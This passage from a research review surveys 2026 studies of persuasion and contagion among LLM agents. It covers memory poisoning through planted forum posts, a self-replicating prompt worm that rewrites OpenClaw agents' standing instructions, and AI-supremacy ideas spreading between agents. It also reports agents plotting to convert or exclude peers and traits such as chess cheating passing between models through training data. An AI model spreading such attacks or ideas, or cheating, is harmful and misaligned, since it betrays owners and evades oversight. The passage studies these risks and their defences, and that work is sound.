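The researchers argue that all three reflect how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. When the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap, for example, agents needed more endorsements to accept 22°C. A formula that adds the three effects explained 92% of the variation in thresholds on one model and 80% on the other. Mistral's thresholds departed from the formula more often because the model tended to accept or reject a source outright.

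The curves for the standard agent indicate complex contagion, and they had the same shape when the claim was about the next day's commute. When Banerjee and Moghaddas let the agents influence one another, identical starting conditions near the tipping point led to widespread acceptance in some runs and little in others.

An agent can also claim expertise it lacks. Bajaj and Tiganj found in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) that language models accept claims more readily from self-described experts, even when the claims are wrong. On a forum that does not verify identities, calling itself an expert would give one account some of the effect of several endorsements.

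### A simulated social network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce, is a much larger study. It used four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections." The researchers placed the agents on five networks of 18 to 42 accounts, copied from who followed whom on Twitter. They ran every combination of model, statement and network twice with one persuader and twice with two opposed persuaders, for a total of 4,400 runs.

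Each run lasted ten rounds. The persuader, placed at the most-followed account, acted first. The other agents then read a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies, and could post, comment, repost, like, follow others or do nothing. Posts from accounts they followed always qualified for the feed, and any other post had a 30% chance of qualifying. These agents all saw the same snapshot of the network each round, so a repost by one could influence the others only from the next round on.

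After each round, the researchers applied a belief probe, which asked each ordinary agent how far it agreed with the statement on a seven-option scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. The options have values from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and the agent's score is the average of these values weighted by the probabilities. The following example uses invented probabilities.

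| Answer | Value | Probability before reading | Probability after reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| Lean to agree | 0.67 | 30% | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 0.83 | 10% | 20% |
| Strongly agree | 1.00 | 0% | 20% |

The agent's score rises from 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.58, before reading to 0.70 afterwards. The study counts a change of at least 0.10 as movement and a final score of 0.60 or more as support, so this agent would count as converted. Yet its most likely answer is still "neutral". The probe can detect a shift that a single answer would hide, but an agent may count as converted without changing the answer it would give.

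With one persuader, most agents in the four sparser networks moved towards the persuader's position. Far fewer did in the densest network, which had 65% of all possible links. With two persuaders, the pattern reversed. The table gives the percentage of agents that moved towards the persuader who supported the statement.

| Model | One persuader, sparser networks | One persuader, densest network | Two persuaders, sparser networks | Two persuaders, densest network |
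|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 22.2 | 48.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 31.4 | 37.0 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 68.0 |

The researchers suggest that in a dense network, talk among peers outweighs the influence of a lone persuader. They think that when two persuaders compete, the same connections reinforce whichever side gains an early lead. The one-persuader result may instead reflect how the researchers set each agent's starting view. They based it on the agent's closeness to the persuader, so nearly everyone in the densest network began in agreement and had little room to move further. This cannot explain the rise with two persuaders, because starting views in those runs were centred on neutral. But the whole comparison depends on one dense network of 30 accounts, and the study did not test random starting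 views.

Opposition also changed where agents ended up. With one persuader, average scores moved towards the persuader and away from the view the model expressed when asked without any network. With two opposing persuaders, average scores finished much closer to that original view, but individual agents still moved a good deal. Among GPT-4o agents facing two persuaders, 57.8% started near neutral and moved back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. The proportion that ended up opposing the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%. Adding a critic to a group of agents may therefore bring the average back towards the model's original view while leaving individual agents' views less stable.

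The wording of the agents' personas may have inflated the movement measured with one persuader. Each agent had an assigned starting score between 0.1 and 0.9, which the software turned into a sentence about its opinion. In the one-persuader version, none of these sentences expressed disagreement. A score of 0.5, the neutral point on the probe, became "somewhat agree", which the probe scores as 0.83. An agent that ignored every post and answered according to its persona would still have scored 0.33 higher than it started. For all four sentences, the matching answer is at least 0.10 above the assigned score, which is enough to count as movement.

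The paper describes both an assigned starting score and a probe before the first round, so it is unclear how far this affected the results. If the assigned score was the baseline, agents could appear persuaded when they were not. The sentences in the two-persuader version match the probe much more closely. Neither version included runs without a persuader, which would have shown how much scores drift on their own.

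A small additional test suggests that the content of the messages did matter. The researchers reversed the meaning of four statements and left the networks unchanged. With two persuaders, both GPT models then moved in the opposite direction. With one persuader, GPT-4.1 did too, but GPT-4o still moved slightly in the original direction.

### Direct and relayed exposure

The researchers also recorded how each message reached its reader. In direct exposure, an agent read something the persuader had written. In relayed exposure, an ordinary agent that was on the persuader's side at the time passed on the persuader's content, for instance by reposting or restating it. The researchers used a linear regression to estimate how much an agent's score changed in a round for each additional exposure of either kind. With two persuaders, the estimates were as follows.

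| Model | Direct, supporter | Direct, opponent | Relayed, supporter | Relayed, opponent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | +0.0055 | −0.0069 | −0.0003 | −0.0017 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.0042 | −0.0055 | +0.0004 | −0.0022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.0025 | −0.0037 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.0031 | −0.0050 | +0.0002 | −0.0053 |

For GPT-4o, ten more direct exposures to the opponent would be associated with a fall of about 0.07. An agent had roughly 50 direct exposures to each side over ten rounds. The researchers estimate that these exposures add up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent, depending on the model.

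Relayed messages from the opponent were associated with a total fall of only 0.015 to 0.053. Per exposure, however, the gap between relayed and direct messages was sometimes much smaller. The estimated effect of a relayed message from the opponent was about a tenth of that of a direct one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a quarter for GPT-4o and slightly larger than that of a direct one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Relayed messages from the supporter had almost no measurable effect.

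The relayed estimates come closest to measuring contagion, because they concern agents that were not instructed to persuade anyone. The study also reports that agents which later amplified a persuader's position had usually moved substantially on the probe beforehand, as would be expected if agents take up a message and then pass it on.

The researchers call these effects associations because they did not assign exposure at random. All agents in a run used the same model. If that model tends to reject a statement, more agents will oppose it and relay opposing posts, and more readers will move against it, even if the relays have no influence. When the researchers adjusted for differences between topics and networks, the estimates for relayed exposure to the opponent shrank and lost statistical significance. They became significant again when the researchers also adjusted for each agent's previous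 score. The researchers think the effect had been hidden because extreme scores tend to return towards the average. The estimates for direct exposure in runs with two persuaders deserve more confidence, because they kept their signs and remained significant under every adjustment.

With one persuader, neither direct nor relayed exposure reliably predicted movement. No estimate exceeded 0.0009, and the signs varied. Yet a large share of agents moved, which is hard to explain unless something other than the number of messages caused much of the movement. The persona wording may have contributed, or the persuader's first few posts may have had most of the effect, with later ones adding little.

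### Whether the probe measures belief

A probe score describes how likely a model is to choose certain letters after a certain prompt. In the network study, that prompt contained the agent's persona, recent posts, the agent's recent actions and a statement that it could update its beliefs. The researchers argue that showing the whole feed makes the probe measure an overall position instead of agreement with the latest post. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat belief change as a yes-or-no outcome and so miss gradual yielding, which a graded score can capture.

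Still, a model may give a more favourable answer simply because its input contains favourable text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated targets in four-turn debates. Both targets based on language models shifted even when the persuader used trivial arguments. A shift in score alone therefore cannot show that an agent found an argument convincing.

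A stricter test is to question the agent again after it has dealt with other material. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) did this, with eight unrelated interactions between the persuasion and the final question. For the GPT and Mistral models tested, every persuasion tactic increased the share of opinion changes that lasted, and appeals to authority and evidence worked best. Llama showed the most lasting changes with no persuasion tactic. Without the no-tactic comparison, the researchers might have credited the tactics with changes that would have happened anyway.

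In the network study, only 0.18% of agents' messages announced a reversal of view, and 12.4% softened an earlier position. The researchers conclude that anyone who monitors text alone will miss important shifts in belief. A less worrying possibility is that the probe may be picking up small changes in probability that don't affect what agents say or do.

Zhao and colleagues define persuasion as a change in the answer, which avoids the question of whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. Assessing risk does not require settling that question, but an owner needs to know whether a higher score makes an agent more likely to act on the claim, for example by installing a recommended skill. The network study could not test this because its agents had no such actions available.

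### When being persuadable is a fault

An agent should accept a correction when another agent points out a mistake in its calculation. Researchers therefore need to compare how often an agent accepts good arguments with how often it accepts bad ones. An agent that accepts 30% of good arguments and 30% of bad ones is no better at telling them apart than an agent that accepts none.

The belief-box experiment comes closest to this comparison, because arguments ran in both directions. Instructing agents to be more open-minded increased their acceptance of both the favoured and the rejected view, so it made them more changeable but not clearly better judges. The factual task of Zhao and colleagues produced real errors but included no helpful corrections. The policy statements in the network study have no correct answer to compare with, and an agent that changes its view on congestion pricing after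 reading a sound argument has not made a mistake.

The padding results are better evidence of a defect, because meaningless text gives no reason to change either a right or a wrong answer. An agent swayed by padding is vulnerable even when the message is true, since someone else can use padding to promote a falsehood. Trusting false claims of expertise is a similar weakness. A test of argument detection should therefore measure whether the prompt reduces the effect of padding while leaving agents willing to accept valid corrections.

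### What carries over to real agents

On real networks, agents can act through tools, and much of what they read is more specific than a policy debate. Opinions are probably easy to change through persuasion, since Zhao and colleagues found them easier to shift than factual answers. An agent might agree with a post about a new payment service and still refuse to send money to it, because its owner's instructions require approval. It might also follow a command that looks like routine maintenance without changing any opinion. The probe results cannot predict how often either would happen.

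The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other three models in the network study date from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, and models that reason before answering, resist wrong arguments better, which is some reason to expect newer agents to be persuaded less often. They also found that the persuader's ability made little difference, so there is less reason to expect newer agents to be far more persuasive.

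Work from 2026 has begun to use newer models, though mostly to study other questions. The study of simulated debate targets used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as persuaders. Their ranking changed with the target, so a score against one simulated target is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is in general. That experiment was meant to model human persuadability and does not replicate the network study. A replication would need current models as ordinary agents, random starting views and some runs without a persuader. Offering the agents a harmless purchase would also show whether their actions match their scores.

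## Experiments on what agents retain and pass on

Most of the persuasion experiments measured an agent's answer soon after it read a message. In 2026, researchers tested whether influence carries over through the context window, an agent's memory files and a model's weights. Some also tested whether an affected agent passes the message on.

### From a background check to the owner's answer

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false claim that an OpenClaw agent reads during a heartbeat can later change its advice to its owner. A heartbeat is a scheduled check that by default shares the owner's session. The researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook and planted posts that contained misinformation but no instructions to the agent. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial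 services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist.

Five OpenClaw agents read the posts. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but each had a different personality. The researchers then gave each agent a related task, such as choosing which software version to install. They counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the bad option, or cited the fake paper, without mentioning the problem.

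To test the context window, the researchers set the task in the same session, right after the heartbeat. When a forum moderator wrote the post and every comment agreed with it, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs with the bold agent and 17% with the sceptical one, and the average for all five agents was 47%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's rank. If at least one comment expressed doubt, the success rate fell sharply, even when the author was a moderator. Giving the agents a web search tool lowered the average only to 44%, because some agents did not use it and others searched but still trusted the post.

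To test memory, the researchers had the agent do some unrelated tasks after the heartbeat, and then its owner asked it to save what it had learned. The request ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the whole session, but it never mentioned the post. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent the task. In one version of the test the agent had read only the false post, and in the other it had browsed a feed of 20 posts, one of them false. The table gives percentages of runs without web search.

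| Owner's request to save | Claim saved, single post | Attack succeeded, single post | Claim saved, feed of 20 | Attack succeeded, feed of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual hint | 26.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Polite request | 40.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Direct instruction | 64.4 | 42.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Explicit review of the session | 91.1 | 75.6 | 28.9 | 17.8 |

The first row is good evidence that the memory files carried the influence, since no attack succeeded in a new session when the agent had saved nothing. The feed is the more realistic test, and even the strongest request succeeded there in fewer than one run in five. Each percentage appears to come from 45 runs (five agents and nine claims), so the dip at "direct instruction" in the feed version is a difference of only two runs. Web search protected agents more in a new session than in the original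 one. After the strongest request, it lowered the success rate from 75.6% to 42.2% for the single post and from 17.8% to 11.1% for the feed.

The first row also suggests that the danger is limited, because no false claim reached memory unless the owner asked the agent to save something. But the researchers did not separately measure the notes that OpenClaw prompts agents to save during long conversations. They used one model and a version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February removes heartbeats from the session record when there is nothing to report, but the researchers argue that the risk remains as long as the agent reads strangers' text in its owner's session.

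Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest several defences but tested none of them:

- **Recording where a memory came from.** A saved note may not show that its source was a stranger's post, so the agent can later present the claim as its own knowledge. A label would help only if the model then gave the claim less weight, which is uncertain given how readily these agents trusted agreement among strangers.
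- **Running the heartbeat in a separate session.** This existing option would keep the post out of the conversation that the owner asks the agent to save, but the agent could still write a note during the separate session.
- **Showing owners what the agent read.** By default, owners see nothing of a heartbeat that raises no alert. A log would let them trace bad advice to its source, if they read it.
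- **Checking before sensitive tasks.** The agent would verify anything it had learned in the background before using it to install software or move money. The modest benefit of optional web search suggests that such a check would have to be compulsory.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A false claim in one agent's memory mainly harms that agent's owner, unless the agent passes it on. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that spread among simulated email assistants as they looked up old messages to write new ones. Zhang, Wei and colleagues write in *AgentWorm* (2026) that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant, and that it stopped spreading once the assistants' searches no longer returned the email containing the prompt.

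Zhang, Wei and colleagues designed a longer-lasting attack and tried it on unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed network. They wanted to make an agent add lines to its own standing instructions, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. They counted a trial as a success only if the change persisted, a test command ran after a restart, and the agent passed the attack on while handling a routine request.

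The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% for agents on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on MiniMax-M2.5, with DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super in between. Attacks delivered through a malicious skill succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Agents may trust a skill's set-up instructions more because installing a skill normally involves following them. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and for DeepSeek the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after all three.

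The added lines were still in place after five restarts in all 90 follow-up trials. The researchers then followed the attack along chains of up to five further agents. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps as a skill but 3.0 as a direct message, because each agent reworded the message and weakened it. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a peer. Hammond and colleagues saw a similar loss in rewritten news articles. Skills and links avoid this loss because agents pass them on unchanged.

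From these results, the researchers estimate reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2, which would mean rapid growth. They multiplied the measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent in each round. Each contact in the trials could involve up to 24 turns of conversation aimed at one agent, far more pressure than a forum post applies. The researchers expect lower rates in practice because people may intervene and other messages compete for an agent's attention.

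They then tested two of OpenClaw's built-in controls on four of the models. One restricts the commands an agent may run. The other is a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear when the session ends.

| Control | Change persisted | Command ran | Agent passed the attack on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

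Restricting commands prevented the immediate damage, but the agents could still infect others. The sandbox stopped the spread because it kept the standing instructions from changing, though it would presumably also discard an agent's useful changes to the same files. Of 50 real configurations that owners had published on GitHub, none had either control switched on. Owners who publish their settings may not be typical, but this suggests that few people use these protections.

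Written rules in the agent's instructions were less effective. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The most specific rule, which forbade the agent to change its own files at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37%. When a rule failed, the agent had typically read it in the same file as the malicious lines and followed the malicious lines because they gave more concrete steps.

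### Ideas that spread by persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would spread an idea because they had come to favour it. An attack disguised as routine set-up is weak evidence of that. The study used ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to recruit others. Two were fairly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.

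The researchers had a language model rewrite their messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. Their results therefore show how far a carefully optimised message can spread, and an ordinary post would probably spread less well.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to hold an idea and spread it through private messages. Another agent counted as converted only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. The benign ideas spread among agents on nearly every model tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

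Conversion could change what the agents did as well as what they wrote. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku switched from their coding task to working on software for translating whale calls. In the AI supremacy runs, agents on Gemini often wrote scripts to preserve the message, but they probed the surrounding network in only one run in 20. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

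The second experiment used agents modelled on OpenClaw, which met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting. An idea could survive only if an agent saved it in a file and brought it up at its next meeting. Some messages lasted for ten steps with their content mostly intact. Others spread just as well but changed along the way. One began as praise of American technological dominance and ended as a harmless remark that agents depend on Linux and a common type of processor. The versions whose content changed least included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

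According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning about such ideas in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. Written rules worked far less well against the OpenClaw attack. That attack looked like ordinary maintenance, so an agent may not have recognised it as something the rules forbade. The two studies also used mostly different models, which may explain part of the gap. An attacker who knew about the warning could breed new messages against agents that have it.

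### Traits that pass through training data

If a developer trains a model on text that agents wrote, deleting the manipulative posts first may not keep their influence out of the weights. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on text the teacher produced, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first showed this with a teacher told to love owls, as recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). Students trained on the teacher's number sequences came to prefer owls too, but only if they were built from the same base model as the teacher.

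Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically by the fact that two copies of one model start with identical weights. Whatever gave the teacher its preference for owls also slightly changed which numbers it produces. Training the student to match those numbers tends to move it in the same direction as the teacher, so it picks up the preference too. In a model that started from different weights, the adjustments that reproduce the numbers need not have anything to do with owls.

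Dubiński and colleagues found that more complex traits can pass in the same way. They taught one teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training.

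These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text, and a forum shows only the text. Repeating the French test with text alone took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French for at most 17% of the relevant prompts.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models to measure how much the shared starting point matters. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and checked whether its student named that animal more readily than every comparison student whose teacher lacked that preference.

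| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared base was therefore not necessary, but it made the effect much larger. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Numbers drawn at random with the teacher's frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in models from another family.

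Researchers disagree about whether traits can pass between unrelated models through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. Any transfer between families through numbers thus seems weak. Transfer may be stronger through ordinary language. The same paper cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through natural-language text, which resembles forum posts much more than number sequences do.

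The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a model's weights were adjusted instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and uses less computing power. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all the weights adjusted, but in a much smaller model. The effect also depended on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, and in 13% when it had none. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

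Filtering by topic is a weak defence against subliminal learning, because text can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Developers could avoid training a model on text from models that share its base model, but they would need to know which model wrote each post. Filtering text would also miss the kind of transfer described in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a student model trained only on its own output and picked up a hidden trait through the scores another model gave that output.

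### Whether agents learn the technique

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed a particular message or idea from agent to agent, as did Zhang, Wei and colleagues, so neither group tested whether agents reuse a manipulative technique for a different purpose.

Some behaviour in the coding experiment comes close to this. Agents that adopted a harmful idea during the experiment planned together how to convert the remaining agents or shut them out of the project. They may have learned these tactics from the messages they received. But many of those messages included instructions to recruit others, and the models may already have known the tactics from training. The agents also used the tactics only in support of the idea they had adopted.

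In the chess experiment, a tendency to cheat passed from teacher to student through training data, so a general tendency to manipulate might pass the same way. But cheating at chess is far easier to measure than manipulation, and the teacher and student shared a base model.

A direct test could give two groups of agents the same false claim about a crypto token, with an invented deadline added for only one group. Each agent would then try to persuade another agent of something unrelated. If the agents that had seen the deadline invented more deadlines than the others did, they would have picked up the technique. Repeating the persuasion task in a new session would show whether they had kept it in memory.

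## Observational studies of who was acting on Moltbook

In the experiments, researchers knew that every participant was a language model. On Moltbook, a post may come from an agent acting on its heartbeat, an agent whose owner has just told it what to write, a simple script, or a person sending commands directly to the server. The source matters for contagion because scripts and people can spread a manipulative message, but only an agent that reads the feed can take it up in the way the experiments measured.

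### Registered, verified and active accounts

At the end of January 2026, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected and discovered that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that registration had no rate limit, so anyone could inflate the total with an automated loop. Counts of active accounts are much lower.

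| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Accounts |
|---|---|---:|
| 31 January | Registered agents, according to the site | 1,500,000 |
| 5 February | Authors since launch, from the first version of Li's paper | 22,020 |
| 10 February | Authors since launch, from the later version by Li | 55,932 |
| 11 February | Accounts active on the busiest day, from Zerhoudi and colleagues | 33,790 |
| 9 March | Accounts with at least one post since launch, from Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 |
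| 6 June | Agents with a verified human owner, according to the site | 206,839 |
| 6 June | Registered agents, according to the site | 2,895,874 |

In June, about 7% of registered agents had a verified owner. Verification links an account to a person but does not establish that a language model writes its posts. In February the site added a puzzle meant to keep humans out, but a person can pass it by giving it to a language model. Some researchers nevertheless took the site's description at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society of more than two million agents that interact without human users.

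Zerhoudi and colleagues found a very different ratio of agents to owners from Wiz's. They linked agent profiles to 106,916 accounts on X, and all but eight of these accounts controlled exactly one agent. The two counts probably describe different populations, since Wiz saw every registration and Zerhoudi's team collected public profiles. The first version of Li's paper supports this explanation. In data up to 5 February, Li identified 18,651 owner accounts on X for 22,020 agents that had posted, so most of the 1.5 million registered agents had probably never posted.

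Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, but one person can open many empty X accounts. The typical owner's account had no followers, and 71.1% of owners' accounts had neither a picture nor a biography.

Most Moltbook accounts were active only briefly. Of the 53,809 with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended on 9 March. An agent that posts once a week could count as having left under this cutoff, but daily activity had also been falling since 11 February. The data stop the day before Meta bought the site, and the June figures are running totals that do not fall when agents leave. A post dated 29 July shows the site was still in use, although it came from a simple bot belonging to another website.

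### Posting times as evidence of human control

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that checks Moltbook on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals. If its owner also has it post whenever the owner gets an idea, the intervals will be less even. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean, measures this unevenness. Here are two invented accounts, each with six posts over 20 hours.

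| Account | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3, 5, 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 6.0 | 1.50 |

Li classifies accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous, such as A, and those with values above 1 as human-influenced, such as B. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 82% of authors had too few posts to classify.

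These shares changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, dated 7 February, Li classed 26.5% of accounts with at least three posts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. The later version added five days of data, and Li attributes the change partly to this longer window, in which more accounts turned out to be irregular.

An autonomous agent can look irregular for several reasons, one of which is that it may not post on every visit. If an agent checks the site at fixed intervals and posts with independent probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits would score 0.71, which is in the unclear range. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5.

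A change in the schedule can push the score above 1. The switch from four-hour to half-hour visits on 5 February fell in the middle of Li's later data. An agent that posted exactly on schedule, with 10 intervals of four hours and then 40 of half an hour, would score 1.17 and count as human-influenced.

The outage after the security breach creates the same problem. The method described in the paper's first version uses all the intervals between an account's posts, with no exception for the outage. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. An agent with 20 four-hour intervals and one 68-hour gap would score 1.9.

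When Li looked at shorter periods, the autonomous share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February. Li notes that accounts generally look more regular over short periods, but these figures are also what we would expect if the outage had distorted the overall result. The outage cannot explain everything, because the share was only 9.2% around the launch peak, before the outage could have left a gap in any account's record.

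Li's method would also wrongly class an account as autonomous if a person scheduled its prompts at even intervals or its owner wrote a standing instruction to promote a token on every visit. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, nearly twice the six visits that a four-hour schedule allows, so many of them must have followed some other schedule or posted several times per visit.

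Li's main check on the method uses the outage. The site had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all accounts. Li takes this as confirmation that human-run accounts returned first. Elsewhere, though, Li attributes the high autonomous share of 3–6 February to heartbeat-driven agents returning first. The outage is a weak test if either order can count as confirmation. The comparison may also be partly circular, because any account that posted both before and soon after the outage has a long gap in its record, which could itself make its timing irregular. The 36.9% figure was also carried over from the paper's first version, although the later version puts the overall share at 54.8%.

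The other checks supported the method less as the data grew. In the first version, irregular accounts were more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional material. Li argued that these relationships would not appear if timing reflected only random variation. In the later version, timing had no significant association with owners or content, which Li now takes as a sign that the measures capture different kinds of human involvement. The content test was cruder the second time, which may explain part of the change, but by the first version's reasoning the result counts against the method. Li also acknowledges having no accounts for which it was known who was in control, and warned in the first version that errors might remain because the work was hurried, AI-assisted and done in less than two weeks.

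Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in almost the opposite way. They examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting in early March, and 99 acted at irregular intervals. But the typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and one account produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No human types that fast, so the researchers infer that programs were acting in bursts. They counted comments as well as posts and chose the heaviest users, while Li counted only posts and included much quieter accounts, so both could be right about their own samples. A person may have started these programs without prompting each post.

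Li's collection may also be incomplete. Li describes the 226,938 posts up to 10 February as exhaustive, but in *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public collections and found 356,389 posts from 9 February alone that consisted only of code for creating a crypto token. These posts made up 96% of that day's total and were almost certainly automated. Li's percentages describe a minority of accounts in what may be a partial record. They are reasonable evidence that the site held a mixture of agents, people and scripts, but not of the proportions of each.

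### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that had made headlines, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism. For each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the first account to use them, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Share before outage | Share after restart |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
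| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not given | 2.5 times lower |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| "My human" | Too few posts to tell | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to tell | 0.75% | 0.48% |

Li attributes the first four themes to people. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of the secret languages theme remained uncertain.

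The finding that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the first accounts could be classified, and 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The keywords were also broad. Those for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first account to use such a word may not have written the post that spread. The drop after the restart could reflect fading novelty or the flood of promotional posts. "My human" fell by a factor of 3.9 even though Li does not attribute it to human prompting, so a steep fall is weak evidence of a human author.

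Individual cases provide better evidence. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. The *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers posted on Moltbook himself by copying the commands that agents use. These cases establish that people wrote or faked some of the most alarming material, but not how much of the rest came from agents acting alone. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which examined about 47,000 early posts, called authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

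### Conversation or parallel posting

If agents influenced one another, their conversations might contain signs of it. Three studies looked for such signs over different periods. Reciprocity is the share of commenting links that run both ways, meaning that both accounts have commented on each other's posts.

| | Li | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data end | 5 February | 28 February | 9 March |
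| Comments | 405,707 | 3.2 million | 6.7 million |
| Posts with no comments | Not given | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| Conversations that reach a reply to a reply | Not given | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Reciprocity | 1.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

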